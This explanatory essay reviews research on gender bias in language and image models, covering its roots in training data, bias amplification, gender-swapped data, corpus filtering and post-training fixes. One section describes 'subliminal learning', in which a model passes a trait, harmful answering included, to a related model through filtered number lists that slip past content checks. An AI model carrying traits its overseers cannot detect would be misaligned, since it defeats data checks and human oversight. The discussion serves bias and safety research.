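The researchers also tested whether the images affect people. They had 459 Americans search Google for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things such as apples, then estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Those who picked a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who picked one of a man. However, participants chose their own pictures, so some of this gap reflects what they already believed. Even in the group that saw no pictures of workers, people who thought an occupation was mostly female estimated its workers to be about 2.2 years younger. Searching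 for pictures of workers widened that gap by 0.8 years, which is probably closer to the images' real effect.

For the ChatGPT test, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, each for a named applicant. On average, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. The model then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, but age helped men more than women, and older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

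The invented CVs are good evidence of a gendered default, but the scores are harder to interpret. Older applicants usually had more experience, so a preference for them could be reasonable. The men's and women's CVs also differed, whereas audits such as Rozado's use identical ones. Researchers cannot use the test to trace the age gap to its source, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o mini's training corpus. Guilbeault and colleagues found similar distortions on the web and in ChatGPT, which is consistent with ChatGPT having learned them from the web.

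### Comparing a model with its own training data

Researchers need both the model and its training data to trace a bias more directly. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, did this for a collection of 400 million captioned web images. They used software to label the apparent gender of the people in the images. For each of 2,261 occupations and social roles, they calculated what share of the images with captions mentioning it showed women, leaving out images that showed both sexes.

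They then measured gender bias in CLIP, which matches images to text, and in Stable Diffusion, which generates images. These models had learned from this collection or similar data. The share of women in the data explained about 60 to 70% of the variation in the models' bias. The researchers suggest that the rest comes from indirect associations, more complicated effects of the data, or amplification by the models. Errors in the automatic labels could also explain some of it.

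The 60 to 70% figure measures how well the data predicts differences between roles, not how much of the bias would disappear if the data were balanced. Suppose women make up 60% of the teachers, 40% of the doctors and 20% of the pilots in a set of images, and a model trained on those images generates 40%, 20% and 0%. The data explains 100% of the variation between the three occupations, but something else must have caused the model to produce 20 percentage points fewer women than the data in each one.

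No comparable percentage appears to exist for gender bias in a chatbot. The closest work on language models is *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used OLMo 2 and Pythia. The developers of these models publish the training data and copies of each model saved at many points in training.

Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or phrase, such as one calling Italians "lazy" and one calling them "diligent". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. For each pair, the researchers also used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure whether the model's training corpus links the group more strongly to the stereotyped word. They then checked whether the model favoured the stereotype most in the pairs with the strongest links in the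 corpus.

There was no such relationship before training. It became statistically significant by step 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, each of which is one round of adjustments to the model. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the bias score rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills.

A correlation this early in pretraining is stronger evidence of the corpus's effect than one in a finished chatbot. The people who rate a chatbot's answers may share the stereotypes in its corpus, so they could produce the same correlation even if the corpus had no effect. Early in pretraining, nobody has rated an answer or written a system prompt, so the model can only have learned the association from the text. However, the researchers report a rank correlation, which doesn't measure the share of bias that the text explains.

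Chance also affects which biases a model learns. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that learned from the same data but started with different random numbers. The models' overall bias scores were similar, with standard deviations of about 1 percentage point, but their highest and lowest scores for stereotypes about physical appearance were 19 points apart. Some of that spread may be due to the small number of test sentences, but the result shows that knowing the corpus isn't enough to predict every bias in a model.

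### When the output is more skewed than the data

A model amplifies a bias when its output is more skewed than its training data. In the best-known early demonstration, *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao and colleagues trained a model to describe what people in photographs were doing. In the training images, 67% of the cooks were women, but the model labelled 84% of the cooks in new images as women.

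One reason models amplify bias is that guessing the more common answer every time minimises errors. If a model can't tell whether a cook is a man or a woman, and two-thirds of cooks are women, it will be right most often by always guessing "woman".

Sampling can have the same effect in a chatbot. At temperature T, the software raises each word's probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For the nurse in the invented corpus, whose pronoun is "she" 80% of the time, the results are:

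| Temperature | Chance of "she" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| Close to 0 | Nearly 100% |

This model has learned the corpus perfectly, so the extra skew comes only from the temperature setting. The same effect may partly explain why some models gave every worker in an occupation the same gender in van der Linden and colleagues' test.

Researchers disagree about how to measure amplification. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) objected in *Directional Bias Amplification* that Zhao and colleagues' measure combines two errors: inferring a person's gender from an activity and inferring the activity from the person's gender. The distinction matters for chatbots because a model could make every nurse in its stories a woman and still give women and men the same career advice.

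It is also difficult to choose which part of the training data to compare with a model's output. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification came from differences between the training captions, which often mention gender, and the test prompts, which didn't. Suppose 1,000 captions mention an engineer and 300 of their images show women, but 200 of those 300 captions say "female engineer". Of the 800 captions that just say "engineer", only 100 (12.5%) belong to images of women. If a model asked for "an engineer" generates 15% women, it seems to amplify the bias compared with all the captions (30% women), but slightly reduces it compared with the captions that resemble the prompt.

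*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) tested four models on ambiguous sentences about two workers, asking which one a pronoun referred to. The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose a stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was feminine. Gadhia and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models exaggerate the gender imbalances in the American workforce. But it doesn't show that the models exaggerate their training text. That text may itself be more stereotyped than the workforce, as Garg and colleagues found for news.

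The size of the skew also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024) found that models chose pronouns that followed the gender balance of American occupations, but suggested names for workers that were more evenly split between genders. The type of prompt affected the results more than the choice of model did.

Thaler and colleagues (2026) may offer the most relevant comparison for language models. They traced associations between gender and occupation from the open corpus Dolma to the model OLMo-7B. According to Gadhia and colleagues' summary, the pretrained model amplified the biases in the corpus. Post-training then reduced some of the imbalance but left the occupational stereotypes in place.

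### Comparing training stages of the same model

Post-training may strengthen or weaken a bias that a model learned from text during pretraining. Yahia and colleagues found that overall bias scores changed little during post-training. They then tested whether the model's internal representations of the stereotypes had also stayed the same.

They first scrambled the input for the word that names the group, such as "Italy", to remove the cue for the stereotype. Then they restored the original activation at a single point in the model and measured how much of its preference for the stereotyped sentence came back:

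share recovered = (restored − scrambled) ÷ (original − scrambled)

If the preference is 0.40 originally, 0.10 after scrambling and 0.25 after the restoration, half of the lost preference is recovered (0.15 ÷ 0.30). The researchers repeated this using activations from the pretrained model to restore its post-trained version, and vice versa. The transplanted activations worked about as well as the model's own, so post-training seems to have left the representation largely intact. The strength of the preference did change somewhat. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

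The evidence from Yahia and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that developers need to intervene during pretraining to remove bias effectively. Their models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their tests measured which sentence a model gave a higher probability, not how it answered users. OpenAI found that harmful stereotypes in several ChatGPT models' answers fell to about a fifth of their earlier rate after reinforcement learning. Both results can be right if post-training leaves an association in place but makes it less likely to affect ordinary answers. Benedetto and colleagues suspected something similar when they found stronger bias with unusual wording.

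Post-training can also affect output about men and women differently in ways that a bias score doesn't capture. When Gadhia and colleagues stated a worker's gender in the prompt, OLMo 3's stories about men varied more in content after every stage of post-training than the pretrained model's did, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Its stories about women varied only slightly more than the pretrained model's after training on sample answers (0.27), and not significantly more after the later stages.

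There is no simple explanation in the post-training text for OLMo 3's growing share of female characters either. In the sample answers used for the first stage, feminine words were only 7.7% more common than masculine ones, and most workers in the tested occupations were men. Yet the odds of a female character more than doubled after that stage. The cause may be something that word counts don't measure, such as the style of the sample answers.

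Outside researchers can't make these comparisons for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the developers publish neither their training corpora nor copies of the models from earlier stages of training. They can still test some possible causes, for example by changing the system prompt or the temperature while keeping the question the same. Testing the effect of the training text requires changing it and training a model again.

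## Experiments that change the training data

If biased text causes biased answers, a model trained on altered text should give different ones. The cleanest test is to train the same model twice, changing only the text, but few researchers have tried anything like this with a large model, mainly because of the cost. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report in *Pythia* that their model with 6.9 billion parameters took 33,500 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, spread over 128 GPUs. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists about 30.8 million GPU-hours for the largest version, over 900 times as many, and on faster chips. Because chance also affects which biases a model learns, a careful experiment would need several runs with each version of the text.

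Outside researchers also lack the leading companies' training text, so they use cheaper substitutes. They train small models, repeat only the last part of training, or train a finished model further on a few thousand altered sentences.

### Adding a swapped copy of each sentence

The usual way to alter the text is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. It works in four steps:

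1. The researchers write a list of word pairs, such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen.
2. Software finds every sentence in the corpus that contains a listed word.
3. It makes a copy of the sentence in which the partner replaces each listed word.
4. The model trains on the originals and the copies together.

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, for example, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) changed "the man who pioneered the church" in a Wikipedia sentence to "the woman who pioneered the church".

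The small invented corpus about nurses and engineers from the previous section shows the effect. Each cell gives the number of times the occupation appears near "she" and near "he".

| | Original text | Originals and copies | Copies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 80 / 20 | 100 / 100 | 20 / 80 |
| engineer | 60 / 240 | 300 / 300 | 240 / 60 |

When the training data contains both the original texts and their gender-swapped copies, occupation no longer predicts the pronoun, but the copies alone reverse the stereotype. Webster and colleagues tried both versions, using the copies alone to further train finished models. The copies alone changed the models' associations more than the combined data did, but sometimes linked professions to the opposite gender from the stereotype.

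Swapping also balances patterns that nobody set out to correct. If "she" often appears near mentions of low pay in the corpus, "he" appears near them just as often in the copies. In principle this could remove the salary gap between Emily and James, but only if the words on the list are the model's only cues to gender.

### Swaps that go wrong

Swapping gendered words can make true sentences false. "She is pregnant with her second child" becomes "He is pregnant with his second child", which is rarely true. The separate haemoglobin cutoffs for women and men would also appear reversed as often as correct, so the model might not learn which cutoff applies to which sex.

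Swapping gendered words can also make historical statements false. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), an early paper on the method, avoids changing "Queen Elizabeth" to "King Elizabeth" by leaving a gendered word unchanged when it refers to someone named in the text. This protects facts, but it also leaves the original imbalance in every passage about a named person. Such passages probably contain much of what a model learns about who does which job.

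An alternative is counterfactual data substitution, a variant described in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) that also swaps names, replacing a first name with one about equally typical of the other gender. It replaces sentences instead of adding altered copies, which avoids filling the corpus with near-duplicates. But swapping names can create people who never existed. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), Hossain, Haque and colleagues paired Timothy with Cynthia, and their software turned the former US treasury secretary Timothy Geithner into "Cynthia Geithner" and, in the same sentence, changed "this guy" to "this feminine".

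Even to swap pronouns, the software has to work out the grammar, because "her" becomes "his" in "her desk" but "him" in "I met her". Some languages need more changes. In Spanish, four of the five words change when *El ingeniero nuevo está cansado* ("The new engineer is tired") becomes *La ingeniera nueva está cansada*. Swapping only the noun would train the model on ungrammatical Spanish.

### An early test on BERT

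Webster and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words but doesn't hold conversations. They trained its large version from scratch on Wikipedia text with swapped copies. They also tried leaving the text unchanged and training the original model further with more dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which makes it harder for the model to rely on any one association.

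| Test of BERT Large | Original | Swapped copies | More dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns: bias | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Sentence similarity: bias | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Biographies: bias | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Pronouns: accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The pronoun test checks whether the model links "she" to a profession more readily when more women work in it. The similarity test checks whether the model rates "A nurse is walking" as closer in meaning to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking". In both tests, the bias score is a correlation with women's share of the profession, so 0 is ideal. Swapped copies nearly eliminated the bias in the similarity test, although that result varied a lot between runs, and they barely reduced accuracy. Dropout reduced bias more in the pronoun test but made the model less accurate.

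Neither method helped on the biographies test, in which the model had to identify people's professions. The score measures how strongly the gender gap in the model's errors followed each profession's gender balance. Unlike the other two tests, this one used real text from the web, so it is probably the best guide to practical use. But Webster and colleagues advise caution because they found errors in its labels.

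The word list contained no first names, and the model still completed sentences about Maria differently from sentences about a man. To test how much an incomplete list matters, the researchers swapped only names beginning with A to M. The best version picked the gender of each replacement at random. It reduced the number of completions that depended on gender by 69% for those names and by 20% for names beginning with N to Z, so the names that were not swapped also benefited, but much less.

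### Further training on balanced text

Training from scratch is expensive, so later studies mostly trained existing models further. Hossain, Haque and colleagues collected a few thousand news sentences that mentioned both a gendered word and one of 60 occupations, added copies with the gendered words swapped, and trained BERT on the combined set for 200 passes.

The researchers measured bias by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "[blank] dreams of being a good engineer". For each occupation, they averaged the base-2 logarithm of the ratio over 51 sentences and took the absolute value, then averaged the results over all occupations. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as likely as the other. After the training, BERT Large's score fell from 1.98 to 0.15, which means the typical ratio between the pronouns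 fell from about 3.9 to 1.1. The smaller BERT Base's score fell from 1.27 to 0.08, while its accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones barely changed, from 92.3% to 92.4%.

These are large reductions, but the researchers tested the models on the same 60 occupations they had used in training. They also trained separate models for "he" and "she", for "his" and "her", and for names, so no single model achieved all the improvements. The experiment shows that a few thousand sentences can remove an association the training targets, but it doesn't show how that training affects other associations.

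In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to make the swapped sentences more natural. After the swap, Llama 3 8B rewrote each sentence with more context. The model to be trained then rephrased it several times, and software grouped the rephrasings by meaning. If the meanings vary widely, the sentence is probably confusing for that model. The researchers discarded the most confusing 30% and trained on the rest.

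They measured bias with StereoSet, a benchmark that offers the model a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped way to complete a sentence. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one, so higher is better.

| Model and training | Stereotype score | Language score |
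|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, plain swaps | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT, rewritten swaps | 57.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swaps | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, rewritten swaps | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Rewriting mostly fixed the language quality problem but removed little additional bias. With rewriting, BERT's score was still 7.8 points from 50, down from 10, and GPT-2 kept nearly half of its original distance. In tests of both models on practical tasks, rewritten swaps mostly did no better than plain ones.

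It is also unclear whether swapping caused the loss of language quality. Parihar and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same news articles without swaps, and many passes over such a narrow set of text could harm a model on their own. Webster and colleagues, who trained on all of Wikipedia, lost almost no accuracy.

The language score is essential for interpreting the stereotype score, because a model that can't tell sense from nonsense can also appear unbiased. One older method in the comparison, which removes gender information from BERT's internal representations, had a nearly perfect stereotype score of 49.2. But its language score was 50.3, so the resulting model distinguished sense from nonsense only about as well as chance.

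### Pronouns in the last part of pretraining

The Pythia experiment comes closest to the direct test. Biderman and colleagues took a copy of a model saved shortly before the end of pretraining and repeated the remaining training on the same text in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. Because nothing else changed, any difference between the two final models comes from the pronouns.

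They did this for the last 7% of training, or 21 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), with models of 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion model, they also changed the last 21%. Repeating 7% of the largest model's training would take roughly 2,300 GPU-hours, compared with 33,500 for the whole run.

The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. In WinoBias, the model reads a sentence about two workers, such as a mover and a librarian, and chooses whether "him" or "her" could replace one of them. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Training on the altered text lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. In CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of a more and a less stereotyped sentence, bias also fell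 at every size. The drop was largest in the larger models, which had been more biased before the change. The models remained about as good at predicting the last word of a passage.

This is strong evidence that pretraining text causes some of the bias. However, the intervention removed masculine pronouns altogether rather than balancing the text, which could make a model prefer "her" whatever the occupation. If half the stereotyped answers in WinoBias are "her", a model that always answers "her" will score 0.5 and look unbiased. This can't explain why the largest model fell below 0.5, but it could account for much of the improvement in the smaller ones. Separate results for male- and female-dominated occupations would show whether it does.

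At least 79% of each model's training used the original pronouns, and changing them only at the end was enough to shift its answers. Text used last in training may have an outsized influence, so the same change spread evenly over the whole corpus could have a different effect. The models also had no post-training, so the experiment can't show whether an altered corpus would change the advice a finished chatbot gives.

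### Bias that remains after cleaning

A model can pass a bias test and still keep most of its biased associations. Gonen and Goldberg showed this in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) by examining two well-known methods for removing gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. One method finds the direction that separates "he" from "she" and sets every gender-neutral word to zero along it. The other trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single number, which users can then delete.

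Both methods work by their own definition, since "nurse" ends up no closer to "she" than to "he". But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". In this simplified example with two numbers per word, the first stands for gender and the second for everything else the words have in common:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−4, 5) | (0, 5) |
| receptionist | (−3, 4) | (0, 4) |
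| engineer | (4, −5) | (0, −5) |

The gender number is gone, but the second number still separates the traditionally female jobs from the male one.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender and had software sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups still matched the words' original gender lean 92.5% of the time after the first method, compared with 99.9% before it, and 85.6% of the time after the second. A classifier trained on 1,000 words correctly predicted the original gender lean of 4,000 others 89% of the time after the first method and 97% after the second.

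These experiments changed the embeddings rather than the text, but their findings probably also apply to text, because a word list covers only explicit gender cues. A corpus can have balanced pronouns while Emily's name, her career break and her hobbies still occur together.

But a model doesn't necessarily use all the information that a classifier can recover, and what matters to users is bias in its answers. Editing the gender direction inside a model nearly eliminated the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, even though that method resembles the first one Gonen and Goldberg criticised.

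### Does a fix survive further training?

Companies often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on examples of a specific task. If a bias fix made before fine-tuning still works afterward, a developer can correct one model and everyone who builds on it benefits.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that reducing gender bias in a model before fine-tuning had little effect on its bias afterwards. They adjusted the embeddings of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to remove gender bias to varying degrees, then fine-tuned the model to identify people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. However strong the adjustment was, the fine-tuned model remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

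The biographies used to train the model for the task mattered more than pretraining. When women's share of the biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the model's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. Models with no pretraining developed nearly the same disparities as pretrained models, with a correlation of 0.93 across occupations, so the biographies alone were enough to produce the bias.

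Steed and colleagues equalised the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation, but the pattern of disparities hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94). They suggest that equal numbers don't change how people describe themselves. If female surgeons write about different things from male surgeons, the model can still learn that the men's biographies are more typical of surgeons.

They also trained RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, after removing every mention of words such as "gay" from the training examples. The pretrained model still tended to label harmless comments containing these words as toxic, presumably because it had learned the association during pretraining. A model without pretraining did not. So changing only the pretraining text or only the task's examples could not fix the problem.

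More encouragingly, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that the effects of a bias-reducing training stage can carry over to later tasks, including identifying occupations. In Webster and colleagues' similarity test, fine-tuning brought some bias back, but less in the models they had corrected. The findings may disagree partly because the tasks differ, since Webster and colleagues' corrected models also failed to improve on biographies. Steed and colleagues adjusted the model rather than its pretraining text, so their result doesn't rule out that better text would have helped.

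*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, is the closest to a repeat on more recent models. It tested Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon models on WinoBias, adapting them with prompts instead of fine-tuning. It compared how often a model chose each occupation when the sentence contained a male pronoun and when it contained a female one, first using next-word probabilities and then a multiple-choice question. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94, so the same occupations showed bias in the same direction with both methods.

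The correlation can be high even if the bias shrinks. If every occupation's bias halved, the correlation would still be 1. The stereotyped pattern remained in both models when the researchers asked them a question, but the average bias of Llama 3 70B fell by more than half, from 22% to 10%, while Llama 3 8B's fell only from 37% to 28%.

### Filtering text out of the corpus

Filtering removes documents instead of rewriting them. The simplest filter is a blocklist, which discards any page that contains a forbidden word. If the list includes "rape", the filter will remove a support group's pages for survivors along with violent pornography.

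Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured the side effects of filtering C4, a large English corpus from the web. Its creators had removed pages using a public list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. Only about a third of the excluded pages the researchers sampled were mainly sexual. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" or "gay", were among the most likely to be removed, although many were neither offensive nor sexual.

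The filter also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but about 6% of those in White American English. In a collection of 100 documents in African American English and 1,000 in White American English, these rates would leave 58 and 938, reducing the share of African American English from 9.1% to 5.8%. A model trained on the filtered collection learns from less text by the people the filter might have been meant to protect.

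Newer filters often use a trained classifier to judge the whole document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text that could help someone build biological weapons, using a keyword list to pick out suspicious documents and a classifier to decide which of them to discard. The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models were hard to retrain in the filtered subject, and their other abilities suffered little.

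Dangerous biology is much easier to filter out of training data than gender bias. It appears in relatively few documents, and a model is still useful without them. Gender stereotypes come from millions of ordinary sentences in which nurses are women and engineers are men. No single sentence is objectionable, so a filter would not remove any of them.

Removing openly sexist text from training data could have drawbacks. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues added toxic posts from the forum 4chan to the training text of a small model. The model learned to represent toxicity more distinctly, which made its toxic output easier to suppress afterwards. The researchers did not test gender bias in advice, but a model that has never encountered sexism may similarly be worse at recognising it.

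### Traits hidden in harmless-looking text

A filter can only remove what it can detect. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) showed that one model can pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to it. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and over 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

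This works because the two models start out the same. A model's preference for owls slightly changes the probabilities of everything it writes, even numbers. When a second model with the same starting point is trained to imitate those numbers, the easiest adjustment also moves it towards the rest of the first model's behaviour. The researchers mathematically proved a simplified version of this for models that start with the same parameters.

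The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different families, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5. Putting the numbers in a prompt did not transmit the trait either, so the second model has to train on them to acquire it.

Cloud and colleagues tested preferences for animals and trees, and a tendency to give harmful answers, but not gender bias. A bias in salary advice might pass between models in the same way. An easy test would be to instruct one model to suggest lower salaries to women, train a copy on lists of numbers it generates, then ask the copy for salary advice. A positive result might not apply to the biases that models acquire by themselves, which are much weaker than an instruction to be biased.

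Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. If the two models are closely related, checking that text for stereotypes may not be enough. With unrelated models, the more likely problem is bias that is visible in the text. For example, Parihar and colleagues had Llama 3 8B rewrite sentences to reduce gender bias in BERT, and Llama could have added stereotyped details as it filled in the context.

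### Post-training and instructions instead

Developers can also leave the corpus alone and correct the model later. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two models before and after training on sample instructions and answers, which is part of post-training. Mistral's average bias fell from 41% to 34%, and Falcon's from 31% to 29%, but the pattern across occupations stayed almost the same. The improvement in OpenAI's tests was much larger, but OpenAI measured harm in answers to real requests, and its models had gone through more stages of training.

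Giving the model instructions takes even less work, and any user can do it. Sivakumar and colleagues compared several instructions on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy in the table covers only the sentences that have a correct answer.

| Prompt | Average bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.8% | 94.9% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 94.2% |
| Explain the stereotypes, then answer | 29.0% | 94.0% |
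| Answer with neutral placeholders first | 5.7% | 90.3% |
| Statement that most workers defy the stereotype | 9.3% | 96.0% |

Telling the model to avoid bias hardly helped, and making it reflect on stereotypes made the bias slightly worse. Hiding the gendered words at first worked best, but made the answers somewhat less accurate. False statements, such as that most drummers are women, also worked well here, but a chatbot that treated them as true would give bad answers to other questions. Neither of the successful methods worked consistently across models.

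The type of sentence affected bias more than most of the instructions did. With the plain question, Llama 3 8B's bias was 49% for ambiguous sentences but 7% for sentences with a clear answer. Giving a chatbot more relevant facts may therefore reduce the influence of a user's gender more than telling it to be fair.

Few studies test altered text and instructions on the same model. Parihar and colleagues compare their own method with SelfDebias, which uses a written description of the unwanted behaviour to make biased words less likely as the model generates text. SelfDebias requires no training, and its stereotype score on GPT-2 is 56.1, the same as their method's. Its language score is 87.4, ten points higher than unmodified GPT-2's in the same table. A method that only suppresses words is unlikely to improve a model's language that much, so the two figures probably come from different test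 setups, and the comparison is unreliable.

A better experiment would pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text with gender-swapped copies added, give both the same post-training, and ask each for salary advice for Emily and James, with and without an instruction to ignore gender. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, but varied how much of the pretraining text described AI systems behaving well or badly. They used models with 6.9 billion parameters. More text about good behaviour made the models behave better, and post-training weakened this effect but did not remove it. An experiment of the same size on gender would cost far less than training a leading chatbot.

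## Whether a training dataset can be free of bias

A developer who wants to train a chatbot on bias-free text first has to decide what such text would look like. People use "bias-free" in at least four senses, and a dataset can satisfy one and fail the others.

### Four ways to correct the same sentences

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 sentences about nurses, 900 using "she" and 100 using "he". Suppose also that 85% of the country's nurses are women, and that 10 of the "she" sentences are demeaning.

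| Meaning of "bias-free" | What the developer does | "She" / "he" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the world | Changes 50 sentences from "she" to "he" | 850 / 150 |
| Balanced between groups | Changes 400 sentences from "she" to "he" | 500 / 500 |
| Unchanged when genders are swapped | Adds a swapped copy of every sentence | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Free of objectionable content | Deletes the 10 demeaning sentences | 890 / 100 |

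No dataset can be both 85% and 50% "she", so a developer can't satisfy the top two rows at once. The top row is also ambiguous, because the share of women differs between countries and decades. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* points out that a measurement can be biased only in relation to what it is supposed to measure. The original 900 sentences accurately record how these writers referred to nurses, but they overstate women's share of the profession by 5 percentage points.

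Balancing and swapping both produce equal numbers of "she" and "he" sentences, but swapping is stricter. If all 500 "she" sentences were about bedside care and all 500 "he" sentences were about running a ward, the dataset would be balanced. After swapping, each kind of sentence would appear equally often with each pronoun.

Deleting objectionable sentences barely changes the proportions, since 89.9% of the remaining sentences contain "she". Even a sentence that criticises a stereotype can strengthen it, as Harald Korneliussen argued in a comment on *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. For example, a rant about the association between men and programming puts the two words together again.

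The choice between faithful and balanced data often depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the data. The Gradient's article describes two such assumptions, which Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian set out in 2016. One is that the data are a reasonably good measure of the qualities that matter ("what you see is what you get"). The other is that the groups are alike in those qualities, so any difference in the data comes from unequal opportunities or poor measurement ("we're all equal"). The count of 900 to 100 is the same under either assumption. Someone who thinks few men want to be nurses will see little reason to correct the sentences, while someone who thinks men stay away because people expect nurses to be women will see a reason to correct them.

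### A career break in balanced data

Balancing the pronouns in a dataset can leave other clues to gender in place. Suppose 20% of the 500 "she" sentences in the balanced version mention a career break, compared with 5% of the 500 "he" sentences. That makes 100 sentences with "she" and 25 with "he", so a model can learn that a nurse who has taken a break is a woman 80% of the time and use the break as a proxy for gender.

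Adding swapped copies would fix this, because every break would then appear equally often with "she" and "he". But the copies would preserve any link in the text between breaks and lower pay, so the chatbot might still suggest $4,000 less to any user who mentions a break. If 20% of women and 5% of men mention one, it would tell women to ask for $600 less than men on average (15% × $4,000).

A paired-prompt audit that changed only the name would find nothing wrong with this chatbot, since Emily and James would get the same figure whenever their details matched. Whether the $600 is a bias depends on whether a career break is a good reason to ask for less. The developer could delete every mention of career breaks, but then the chatbot would be little help to someone who wants to explain one to an employer.

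### Is better data the main remedy?

The best-known argument about bias in training data took place on Twitter in June 2020. PULSE, a program that makes pixelated photographs sharp, had turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine learning systems "are biased when data is biased". Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient published an article collecting the posts and discussing the lessons of the exchange.

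LeCun had a reasonable case for blaming the data. PULSE relied on a network trained on mostly white faces, and he argued that the same system would make everyone look African if its developers trained it on faces from Senegal. Engineers used to choose by hand which features a program should consider, and their choices could introduce bias. Modern networks learn the features from raw data, so he considered data the main source of bias. As a remedy, he proposed showing the network each category equally often during training.

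Some practical evidence supports this position. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that face-analysis models gave better results on darker faces once they had better data. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted in Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), says that discrimination by an algorithm is easier to discover and fix than discrimination by people. Replacing pronouns late in Pythia's training also lowered its stereotype scores.

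However, face recognition is an unusually easy case, because the dataset lacked something countable and each photograph had a right answer. The nurse sentences have no such obvious gap, and there is no agreement on how many sentences about male nurses to add.

Collecting better data can also do harm. According to Prospect, Google allegedly sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* accepts the moral case for large, representative datasets but calls collecting them an unsolved problem.

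LeCun and Gebru disagreed less about the causes of bias than their tone suggested. LeCun said he had never called data the *only* cause, and he also named the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it. His critics still thought he gave data too much weight. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, objected that focusing on data excuses algorithm designers from examining their own assumptions.

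### Bias from the objective, the design and the use

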